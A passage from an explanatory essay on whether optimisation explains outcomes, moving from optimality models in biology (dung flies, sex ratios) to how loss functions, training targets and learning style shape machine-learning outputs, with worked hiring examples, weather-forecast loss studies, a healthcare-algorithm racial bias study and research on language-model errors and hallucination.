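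Potochnik relies on mathematical work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman to say when a population can be expected to reach the optimum. If the selection pressure stays constant long enough for a large number of mutations to appear, the population tends towards an optimum or a stable mixture of strategies, whatever its genetic system. Over a short period or in a changing environment, it may not. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, she also separates a strong use of these models from a weak one. In the strong use, a biologist claims that selection was the only important influence on the outcome. In the weak use, the biologist claims only to have described selection's role correctly.

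Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, replies that optimality models don't describe a part of the causal process at all. He uses Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies, whose males mate for 36 minutes on average. Parker observed that a male spent about 156 minutes searching for females and guarding them between matings. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays the next search. If $g(c)$ is the number of eggs fertilised in $c$ minutes of mating, the best $c$ is the one that makes

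$$\frac{g(c)}{156 + c}$$

as large as possible. With the curve Parker measured, that was 41 minutes.

According to Rice, the explanation is that a fly can't spend the same minute on two tasks. This trade-off is not an event, and it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on it. The calculation doesn't describe a sequence of events either. No fly has to pass through the points on the curve, and the model would be the same whatever mating times the flies' ancestors had. Rice adds that biologists build these models on assumptions that are false of every real population, such as that the population is infinitely large and that offspring inherit their parents' behaviour perfectly. Models with such assumptions would be a poor way to describe causes accurately, if that were their purpose.

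He also thinks that ignoring the actual history can make an explanation better. R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a son will have better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and males become more common. The reverse happens when females are scarce. A later generalisation gives the proportion of sons at which the population settles as

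$$r = \frac{C_2}{C_1 + C_2},$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of raising a son and $C_2$ is the cost of raising a daughter. With equal costs, half the offspring are sons, and if daughters cost twice as much, two thirds are. Many different histories lead to the same ratio. Listing the actual history of each species would hide the fact that the history hardly mattered.

In 2014, Batterman and Rice extended this idea to "minimal models", which are extremely simplified but explain the behaviour of very different real systems. They argue that such a model explains because we can show that the details it omits are irrelevant to the behaviour. Their critics reply that it explains in a more ordinary way, by sharing the relevant features of the real systems.

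Rice's reply works well for the trade-off, which is a strange thing to call a cause. It works less well for the claim that the flies reached the optimum. Rice himself requires accurate assumptions about why we should expect the population to reach it, and for flies those are assumptions about what selection does over time. So even if the explanation of why 41 minutes is best is not causal, the explanation of why flies came to mate for about that long is at least partly causal. The disagreement is then over how to classify an explanation with both causal and non-causal parts.

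Rice also objects that Potochnik and others rely too heavily on accurate predictions. A model can predict the right outcome for the wrong reason, so we need independent evidence that its constraints were the real ones. This is a fair warning, but Potochnik states in her 2007 paper that she is comparing explanations already assumed to be true. She also accepts, in *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence*, that optimality models depend on outside sources for confirmation.

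### The same four requirements in a trained model

A machine-learning system fits the list surprisingly well, because engineers have to write most of it down before they can train anything.

| What the explanation needs | Honeycomb | Nora's program |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of success | Wax used | Average squared error on past employees |
| A set of options | Ways of dividing the comb into cells | Every possible value of the multiplier |
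| Constraints | Equal areas and thin walls | The two records and a model with one parameter |
| A reason to think the optimum was reached | Long selection in a steady environment | Gradient descent with a small enough step |

Biologists have to infer what selection was favouring and may get it wrong, whereas the company can look up its loss function. Its explanation still has to cite the measure that the optimiser lowered. The company cares about the cost of staff turnover, but the optimiser lowered squared error, so only squared error can play the role that wax plays for bees. A written record also helps with Rice's worry about getting the right answer for the wrong reason. Training with absolute error would also have led to Nora's rejection, so the evidence of which loss the company used is its code, not her rejection.

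Reaching the optimum is the difficult requirement. In the small hiring example, we can prove that gradient descent reaches it. Each step scales the difference between the multiplier and 1.4 by $1 - 10s$, where $s$ is the step size, so with any positive step size below 0.2, enough steps bring the multiplier as close to 1.4 as we like, from any starting point. Nobody has a comparable proof for bees or for a typical large neural network. The network's loss is not a simple bowl, and engineers often stop training before the loss has finished falling.

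A small shortfall from the optimum may not matter much. Male dung flies stop mating at 36 minutes, five minutes before the calculated optimum. If the number of eggs fertilised follows a simple exponential curve that puts the optimum at 41 minutes, stopping at 36 lowers a male's fertilisation rate by only about half a percent. Selection against stopping early would then be weak, so optimality could explain why the flies mate for about 40 minutes, even though it would not explain why they stop at exactly 36.

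Stopping slightly short of the minimum loss can change a hiring decision. With a step size of 0.05, starting from 0, the multiplier after five steps is about 1.356. The average loss is then 0.21, barely above the minimum of 0.20, but the program predicts 2.98 years for the applicant whose earlier jobs lasted 2.2 years on average, and rejects her. After a sixth step the multiplier is about 1.378, the prediction is 3.03 and she gets the job. If the company stopped after five steps, it can't explain her rejection by saying that the program minimised squared error, because the program didn't reach the minimum and would have accepted her if it had. The explanation has to include when training stopped. She may have no interest in optimisers, but Räz points out that people who don't want a system's inner workings explained may still need an explanation that draws on those workings.

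Nora's rejection is much less sensitive to the details of training. Every multiplier that brings the average loss below 2 lies between 0.8 and 2, and every multiplier in that range gives her less than 3 years. So any training run that fitted the past employees even moderately well by squared error would have led to her rejection, regardless of where it started, how large its steps were or whether it reached the exact minimum. This resembles what Rice admires in Fisher's explanation, since many different histories lead to the same result. It also supports Kasirzadeh's claim better than her own examples from machine learning do, because it concerns one applicant and one output.

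It does depend on the model having only one parameter, because Nora's prediction then can't vary much while the average loss stays low. A network with millions of parameters can fit the same records in many ways that give different predictions for her.

### Four tests

These accounts differ on what an explanation is, but together they suggest four tests for any claim that a design choice explains an output.

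1. Truth: the system must actually have the design that the explanation cites, and any theorem must apply to it. Simplifying assumptions are acceptable if somebody can show that the result survives without them. For example, a theorem about unlimited data needs further argument before it applies to a company with two records.

2. Relevance to the contrast: the explanation must address the alternative that the questioner has in mind. The loss function may explain why the program rejected Nora rather than accepting her, but not why it accepted Aron and rejected her.

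3. Difference-making: somebody must be able to name a change to the design and say what the output would have been. Where the explanation is a mathematical impossibility, the change has to be to the arrangement, such as a second hidden unit or a twenty-fourth strawberry, because nobody can change the mathematics.

4. Attainment of the optimum: if the explanation appeals to what is best by the loss, there must be a reason to think that training came close enough to the best to settle this particular output. For Nora, fairly close was enough. For the applicant with 2.2 years, it was not.

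## How the loss function fixes the best prediction

In the two-employee example, squared and absolute error gave different predictions because a model with one parameter couldn't fit both employees. A more flexible model would have fitted both exactly under either loss. Flexibility doesn't help when people with the same features stay for different lengths of time. The model then has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best prediction depends on the loss.

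Suppose the company still hires anyone with a prediction of 3 years or more, but now has a much longer record and a model flexible enough to make a separate prediction for every kind of applicant. Five past employees had the same features as Nora, and they stayed for 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 years. Suppose also that these proportions hold for everybody like Nora, so more data would not change them. The program should then return the ideal minimiser for her, which is the prediction with the lowest average loss given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

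### From a loss to a number

If the company uses squared error and predicts $a$ years for $n$ people who stayed $y_1, \dots, y_n$ years, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-a)^2.$$

The slope of this expression as $a$ changes is $2(a-\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the mean of the $y_i$. The slope is negative below the mean and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at the mean. The five employees stayed a total of 20 years, so the mean is 4, and the company hires Nora.

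Under absolute error, a prediction of 4 has a total loss of 18 years over the five employees. Lowering it to 3 moves it a year closer to four employees and a year further from one, so the total falls to 15. Lowering it to 2 moves it closer to three and further from two, so the total falls to 14. Lowering it to 1 moves it closer to only two and further from three, so the total rises to 15. The best prediction is the median, which has as many employees above it as below. For Nora it is 2, and the company rejects her.

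The two losses give different best predictions because of the employee who stayed for 13 years. If the prediction is 2, his squared error is 121 and the other four employees' squared errors total 3, so the mean moves a long way towards 13. His stay affects the median only by being above it. If he had stayed for 30 years, the median would still be 2, but the mean would be 7.4.

A third common loss, the pinball loss, treats underestimates and overestimates differently. It takes a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and equals

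$$\alpha\,(y-a)\ \text{ if } y\ge a, \qquad (1-\alpha)(a-y)\ \text{ if } y<a.$$

The best prediction under the pinball loss is the $\alpha$-quantile, a value with a proportion $\alpha$ of the outcomes below it. The earlier lopsided loss, under which Nora was let in, was a pinball loss with $\alpha = 0.8$, apart from a constant factor. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general results for all three losses. The Huber loss squares errors up to a chosen size and grows linearly for larger ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats quantiles, and a family of averages that includes the mean, as limiting cases of the best predictions under a generalized version of this loss.

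| Loss | Best prediction | For Nora | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 4 | Hired |
| Huber, switching at 5 years | Between median and mean | 3 | Hired |
| Absolute error | Median | 2 | Rejected |
| Pinball, underestimates count four times as much | 0.8 quantile | Anything from 3 to 13 | Hired |
| Pinball, overestimates count four times as much | 0.2 quantile | 1 | Rejected |

Kasirzadeh gives no numbers for her claim about the loss, but the ones here support a version of it. If the company used squared error, that helps explain why it hired Nora rather than rejecting her, because absolute error would have led to a rejection. The explanation must also include the man who stayed for 13 years, because if he had left after 7, the mean would have been 2.8 and the company would have rejected her under either loss.

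The explanation also doesn't need to name squared error specifically. Gneiting describes a family of losses, called Bregman functions, that have the mean as their best prediction. One of them, $y\ln(y/a) - y + a$, has a very different form from squared error but also gives 4 for Nora. So the company's use of a loss whose minimiser is the mean made the difference.

Gneiting also ran a simulation to show how much the ranking of forecasters depends on the loss. Three forecasters predict the price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician knows exactly how the price arises and always reports its true mean. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. By squared error, the statistician wins with an average of 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. By absolute error, the pessimist beats her, 0.96 to 0.97, although he ignores all the evidence. When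 the absolute error is divided by the forecast, the optimist wins.

The statistician loses because nobody told her which loss function would be used to score her forecasts. A forecaster with the same knowledge who was told in advance would win both contests by reporting 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean when the error is divided by the forecast. Her evidence is the same in both contests, so only the loss function can explain why her forecasts differ.

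### When one mistake costs more than another

The company may care less about how many years an employee stays than about whether hiring that person turns out to be a mistake. Suppose a program estimates each applicant's probability of success, $p$, and a bad hire costs the company four times as much as a good candidate it misses. If we count a missed good candidate as a cost of 1, hiring has an expected cost of $4(1-p)$, and rejecting has an expected cost of $p$. Hiring is cheaper when

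$$4(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.8.$$

The company expects an applicant with a 0.7 chance of success to do well, but it rejects him because hiring him has an expected cost of 1.2, against 0.7 for turning him away. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 0.5 and he would get the job. He could not learn from any list of his features that the ratio of costs was the reason for his rejection.

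Two of the five employees stayed at least 3 years, so by this method Nora's chance of doing the same is 0.4. She would pass only if the loss for missing a good candidate were more than 1.5 times the loss for a bad hire. With the pinball loss, her predicted stay rises to 3 years at the same ratio, when underestimates are weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as overestimates. Both calculations depend only on how many of the five stayed that long.

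The company can train the program to estimate probabilities accurately and then account for these costs by applying the 0.8 threshold, or it can build the costs into the training loss. In the ideal case, both methods reject the same people. They can reject different people when the model is too simple to get every probability right, a situation that *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) examines. The explanation for a rejection also depends on the method. If the company applies the threshold afterwards, the applicant with a 0.7 chance is rejected because of the threshold, not the training loss, since the program estimated his chance correctly.

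### Losses with the same best answer

Programs that estimate probabilities usually train with log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the program gives an applicant a probability $q$ of success, log loss is $-\ln q$ when the applicant succeeds and $-\ln(1-q)$ when the applicant fails. The company could use squared error instead, which is $(1-q)^2$ after a success and $q^2$ after a failure. For applicants whose true probability is $p$, the slopes of the average losses are

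$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)} \ \text{ for log loss} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(q-p) \ \text{ for squared error.}$$

Expected log loss and expected squared error are both lowest only when the prediction $q$ equals the true chance $p$. In the ideal case, an applicant with a true chance of 0.7 therefore gets 0.7 under either loss and fails the 0.8 threshold. The choice of log loss over squared error then can't explain why the company rejected him.

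Statisticians call such losses proper scoring rules because reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Absolute error on probabilities lacks this property. If the company used it, the expected loss for this applicant would be 0.42 at $q = 0.7$ but only 0.30 at $q = 1$. A program that minimized this loss would report that he was certain to succeed, and he would get the job.

Kasirzadeh's examples of loss functions are least-squares and exponential loss. Suppose the labels are 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the company hires anyone with a score above zero. For an applicant whose chance of success is $p$, the ideal score is $2p-1$ under least-squares loss and $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ under exponential loss. If $p$ is 0.9, the scores are 0.8 and about 1.1. Both scores are positive exactly when $p$ is above a half, so in the ideal case the company would hire the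 same people under either loss.

A small change to log loss can matter more. Focal loss, which is popular in computer vision, multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as $q$, the probability the program gives to the right answer, rises. A common choice is $(1-q)^2$. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) shows that the minimiser of focal loss is in general not the true distribution, and *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that it lies closer to 0.5 than the minimiser of log loss. With the factor above, the best prediction for an applicant with a true chance of 0.9 is about 0.69. If the company applies its threshold of 0.8 to that figure, it rejects him, although it would have accepted him under log loss. He would need a true chance of about 0.98 to pass. The company could avoid the mistake by converting each figure back to the true probability,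 which is possible because the distortion never changes the order of applicants.

Even losses with the same ideal minimiser can lead to different decisions when the model or the training is limited. Suppose a model uses only the number of references and must give applicants with two references exactly twice the probability it gives those with one. The two groups are the same size, and 15% of applicants with one reference succeed, compared with 90% of those with two. The model can't match both figures, and the best fit for applicants with two references is 0.78 under squared error and 0.82 under log loss. With an admission threshold of 0.8, all of these applicants are rejected if the model is trained with squared error and admitted if it is trained with log loss.

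The losses lead to different compromises because they weight errors differently. According to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a weighting of the decision thresholds between 0 and 1. Squared error weights them equally, while log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where there is a large difference between outputs of 0.90 and 0.99.

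The loss function also affects how fast a model learns. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses an idealised classifier with $K$ classes and finds that, compared with log loss, squared error adds a factor of $\frac{K}{K-1}q(1-q)$ to the learning equation, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the right class. At the start, every class has probability $1/K$, so the factor is also $1/K$. With 1,000 classes, learning therefore begins a thousand times more slowly under squared error. If both training runs are stopped at the same early point, the two models can give very different answers, even though they would eventually converge to the same one.

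Squared error still often does well in practice. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) cites work from 2020 in which classifiers trained with squared error did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy. But programs with similar accuracy can give different answers. Two programs that each judge 90% of applicants correctly could disagree about as many as 20% of them.

### Blurred weather forecasts

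In weather forecasting, the loss has changed what a real model predicted. Suppose a storm will bring an extra 10 metres per second of wind to one of two towns, each equally likely. If we forecast the storm for one town, half the time we are exactly right. The other half, we are off by 10 in both towns, because we predicted a storm where there was none and missed it where it struck. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors add up to 0 when we are right and 200 when we are wrong, so the average total is 100. If we instead forecast an extra 5 in both towns, the total is 50 whichever town the storm hits. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is therefore a half-strength storm in each town, even though the actual storm will hit only one of them, at full strength.

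Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a more general version. Let the real weather at some scale vary with strength 1, let the forecast vary with strength $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

$$s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho,$$

which is lowest at $s = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast has only 60% of the real variation. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and they get harder as the forecast looks further ahead, so a model trained on squared error should blur small features most, and increasingly so over time.

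Their remedy starts by splitting the squared error into two parts, which gives

$$(s-1)^2 + 2s(1-\rho).$$

The first part measures whether the forecast has the right amount of variation. The second measures whether the variation is in the right places, but a model can also lower it by reducing $s$. Subich and colleagues replaced the $s$ in the second part with the larger of $s^2$ and 1, so that blurring no longer helps. With a correlation of 0.6, the two losses rank a blurred and a sharp forecast in opposite orders:

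| Forecast | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the real variation | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| All of the real variation | 0.80 | 0.80 |

They started with the published version of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps and was originally trained with squared error. They trained it further on data from 2016 to 2021, applying the adjusted loss separately at each spatial scale, and tested it on data from 2022.

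A model's effective resolution is roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts still vary realistically. For the original GraphCast's five-day forecasts, it was about 1,250 kilometres, the wavelength at which they had lost a quarter of the real energy. With the new loss, it was about 160 kilometres. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calls this the largest improvement from a change of loss in the literature. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The retrained model never lost fine-scale energy in the same way, so Subich and colleagues used the scale at which its longer forecasts began to contain too much energy.

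The extra training might have sharpened the forecasts by itself, so the researchers also retrained GraphCast on the same schedule with ordinary squared error, and again with absolute error. Both versions still blurred small features, although the version trained with absolute error blurred medium-sized ones less. This is a strong reason to credit the changed loss, rather than the extra training, for the sharper forecasts. It makes sense that absolute error didn't remove the blur. If the storm will hit one of three towns, each equally likely, the median extra wind in each town is zero, so the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error contains no storm.

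The change of loss explains only part of the improvement in this comparison. Subich and colleagues also scored groups of forecasts for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, five days ahead, where a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.691, the version retrained with squared error scored 0.664, and the version with the adjusted loss scored 0.653. About 70% of the improvement came from more training with no change of loss.

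Some of the changes show up in single forecasts. Five days before Hurricane Ian in September 2022, both the original and the new model placed the storm within about 125 kilometres of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. So the loss may explain why GraphCast predicted a weak hurricane, but it doesn't explain the predicted position, which hardly changed between the models. The published hurricane comparison uses the original GraphCast, not the version retrained with squared error, so this explanation relies partly on the finding that more training with squared error didn't remove the blur.

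There is also evidence that training gets close to the predicted optimum. While a coarser version of GraphCast trained on squared error, Subich and colleagues tracked its temperature forecasts at a scale of about 400 kilometres. After a brief adjustment, the strength of the variation stayed close to the correlation, as the formula predicts. This is much better evidence than a low final loss, because it tests the specific property the explanation is about.

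### Scoring a set of forecasts

Another way to avoid blur is to have the model produce several forecasts and score them together. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the average distance of the forecasts from the truth minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better, so the subtraction favors varied forecasts. In the example with two towns, suppose one forecast puts the storm in the first town and another puts it in the second. In each town, the average distance from the truth is 5 and the amount subtracted is 2.5, so the score is 2.5. Two identical blurred forecasts score 5 because there is no distance between them to subtract.

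In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a model in this way for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre's earlier model, which used squared error, lost fine detail as its forecasts went further ahead, but the new one kept realistic detail throughout. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the new model also received random noise as an input and built each forecast from a coarser version of the previous state. Without the coarsening, some of its forecasts gained spurious detail.

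In a cleaner experiment two years later, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, 2026) trained three models with the same architecture, data and schedule but different losses. One used CRPS at each point on the map, another used the energy score, which compares whole maps, and the third compared small neighbourhoods. The models were about equally accurate outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the energy-score version did somewhat worse.

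Lang and colleagues then trained twelve smaller models to see how each loss affected fine detail. Point-by-point CRPS and the energy score both controlled it poorly, and losses that scored large and small scales separately did much better. The energy score did poorly even though it is a proper scoring rule whose only ideal minimiser is the true distribution of whole weather maps, including their fine detail. The models trained with it didn't reach that ideal, so the ideal can't explain what they produced. Lang and colleagues suggest that larger models and longer training might reduce the differences between losses.

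Neither set of weather experiments measured how many individual predictions changed, which is the figure that matters most to someone in Nora's position. A count would also need a baseline, because retraining with another random seed changes some predictions even when the loss stays the same. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that two models trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong. If a hiring program is wrong about 10% of applicants, a new seed alone could flip about 10% of its decisions, so seeing 10% flip after a change of loss would not be evidence that the loss had any effect.

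A single training run can make a chance improvement look like an effect of the loss function. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) compares ways of training detectors for fake speech, one of which adds a squared-error term so small that it barely changes the usual cross-entropy loss. With one seed, the extra term appeared to cut the average error rate by 12%, from 0.349 to 0.307. With another seed, the rate was 0.575, the worst of 24 runs.

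### How close training has to come

Nora's case shows how close training must come to the minimum loss for the choice of loss to explain her result. Under squared error, the average loss on the five employees like her is $20.8 + (a-4)^2$. If training brings it within 1 of the minimum, the prediction lies between 3 and 5, and she gets the job. Under absolute error, the minimum is 2.8 and a prediction of 3 has a loss of 3.0, so training has to come within 0.2 of the minimum to guarantee her rejection. When both conditions hold, the choice between the two losses passes all four tests for her result.

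The company normally sees only the average loss over its whole record, which can hide a large error about a few people. If the record covers 1,000 employees and the network predicts 2 years instead of 4 for the five who resemble Nora, the average squared error rises by only 0.02. The company could truthfully report that training had almost reached the minimum, even though the program would reject an applicant whom the ideal minimiser would accept. To explain Nora's result by the loss, the company would have to compare the program's prediction for people like her with how long they actually stayed on average.

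## How the training target and learning style shape answers

So far, Nora's company has trained its program to predict how long people stay, and only the loss has changed. The loss determines whether the best prediction is a mean, a median or something else, while the training target determines which quantity is being predicted. If the company had used supervisors' ratings as its labels, Nora might have scored well even if she was likely to leave soon.

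Kasirzadeh also asks what the outcome would have been if the algorithm had learned without labels (unsupervised learning). That question has no clear answer in Nora's case, because a program without labels might group similar CVs, but it wouldn't predict a length of stay, and somebody would still have to decide which groups to hire from. It is much easier to say what would have happened if a system had kept its learning style but learned a different target, and researchers tried this in one case.

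### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many health systems in the United States run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Because the extra staff and appointments are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% for its program, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

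At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need, without race as an input. It predicted costs reasonably well, and about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% by predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

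Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would therefore rank many Black patients below White patients who were no sicker. The choice to predict cost can thus explain the gap even if nothing went wrong in training, but the explanation also depends on the difference in costs. If equally ill patients had cost the same, predicting cost would not have produced the gap.

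Obermeyer and colleagues tested other targets by training three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, again without race. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
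| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the target changed, so the comparison is direct evidence of what would have happened under a different one. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Changing it to avoidable cost had about half that effect, so anyone who explains the output by citing the target has to specify which other target they are comparing it with.

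In the study's best-known figure, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients in the top group with sicker Black patients until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They didn't retrain the algorithm, so the figure measures the size of the disparity but doesn't show what an algorithm with a better target would do.

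The commercial algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

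All these results concern groups. Suppose there is one place for two patients, one with five chronic illnesses who will cost $9,000 and another with four who will cost $10,000. A perfect cost predictor would select the second patient, whereas a perfect illness predictor would select the first. The target then explains why the cost predictor didn't select the first patient. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't identify real patients in her position, but their figures show there were some. If the top groups were the same size, the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% means at least 12.6 of every 100 places went to different people. A new random seed could also move people in and out of the group, but it would be unlikely to move them so consistently by race.

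The algorithm's score and doctors' judgement together determined who joined the care program, but the doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%.

By the time they published, Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a better target for a future version. Other researchers have since used the case to study flawed labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that picks the least biased of the three targets using data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of input features affects which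 patients such an algorithm selects. With some inputs, changing the target makes no difference. If the only input were the number of chronic illnesses, and sicker people cost more on average, predicting cost and predicting illness would put patients in the same order.

### What a next-word predictor finds hard

Developers first use self-supervised learning to train language models to predict each word of a huge collection of internet text, and people then use the models for very different tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that the original task should still show in the models' mistakes. They compare this to biology, where we can explain a difference in memory between two birds by the problems each has to solve. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much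 less on stored seeds.

One of their predictions concerns ciphers. In the cipher called rot-13, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Every message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the answer is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter, and their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

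$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor can't affect the result. But a trained model's estimates are imperfect, and it might give the right answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong answer a fit of 0.001. If the wrong answer is 10,000 times as likely as text, the products are in the ratio of 0.9 to 10, so the wrong answer scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model should behave as if it calculated these two factors, not that it does.

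To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made each one less likely by swapping in odd words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then less likely still by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the least likely ones. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

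They also predicted that models would do worse on tasks that are rare in internet text, even when those tasks are no harder. Rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places, is about 60 times as common as rot-2, which shifts them by two, because people use rot-13 to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 did much better with rot-13, even though, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out, a bigger shift takes more steps to undo. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

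These results explain differences in accuracy over many questions, but not the particular mistakes. For example, GPT-4 decoded one message as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users" when the answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users". Its bias toward likely text may explain why it replaced an unusual name with a common one, but hardly explains why it replaced "Copyright" with "Prophetic".

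The evidence also has a gap, because McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training. Their prediction could have failed but didn't, which counts in its favour. But to show what difference next-word prediction makes, they would have needed a comparable model trained on a different task, just as biologists had the scrub jay to compare with the nutcracker. People probably also find sensible sentences easier to decode than shuffled ones, even though they weren't trained on internet text.

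The closest parallel to the scrub jay came a year later with OpenAI's o1, a model trained with rewards to solve problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. This was much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The difference returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

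McCoy and colleagues think these results fit their approach, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason but probably also trained it to predict the next word. But almost any result would have fitted. If the gap for unlikely sentences had vanished, they could have credited the reasoning training. OpenAI had not published the details of that training, so the comparison can't show which part of the training helped with rare tasks.

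Those figures come from models that have long since been replaced, and a related test of newer ones gives mixed results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports how well models answer questions about complicated sentences that describe either plausible or implausible events. At the sixth level of complexity, letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy on easy questions by 49 percentage points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones, so it relied less on plausibility. With Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning raised accuracy more for plausible sentences than for implausible ones. A general account of next-word prediction can't explain that difference by itself, since all three models learned from predicting text.

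### False statements and facts seen once

Language models also state plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would do this even if its training text contained no errors. The argument concerns base models, which have learned from text but have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants.

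They start by turning the base model into a judge of statements. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. We count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. Let $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ be the share of the test it gets wrong, and let $\text{err}$ be the share of false statements among those it generates. Then

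$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

This follows from the two ways a model can fail the test. If it classifies a false statement as true, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes generate it. If it classifies a true statement as false, it gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. But there are too few true statements for the misclassified ones to make up that share at such low probabilities, so false statements must make up most of it. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

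A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A version of the formula for questions and answers uses the ratio of valid to wrong responses, which here is 2/364. If a perfectly calibrated model fails 10% of the test, at least 19% of its answers will be false.

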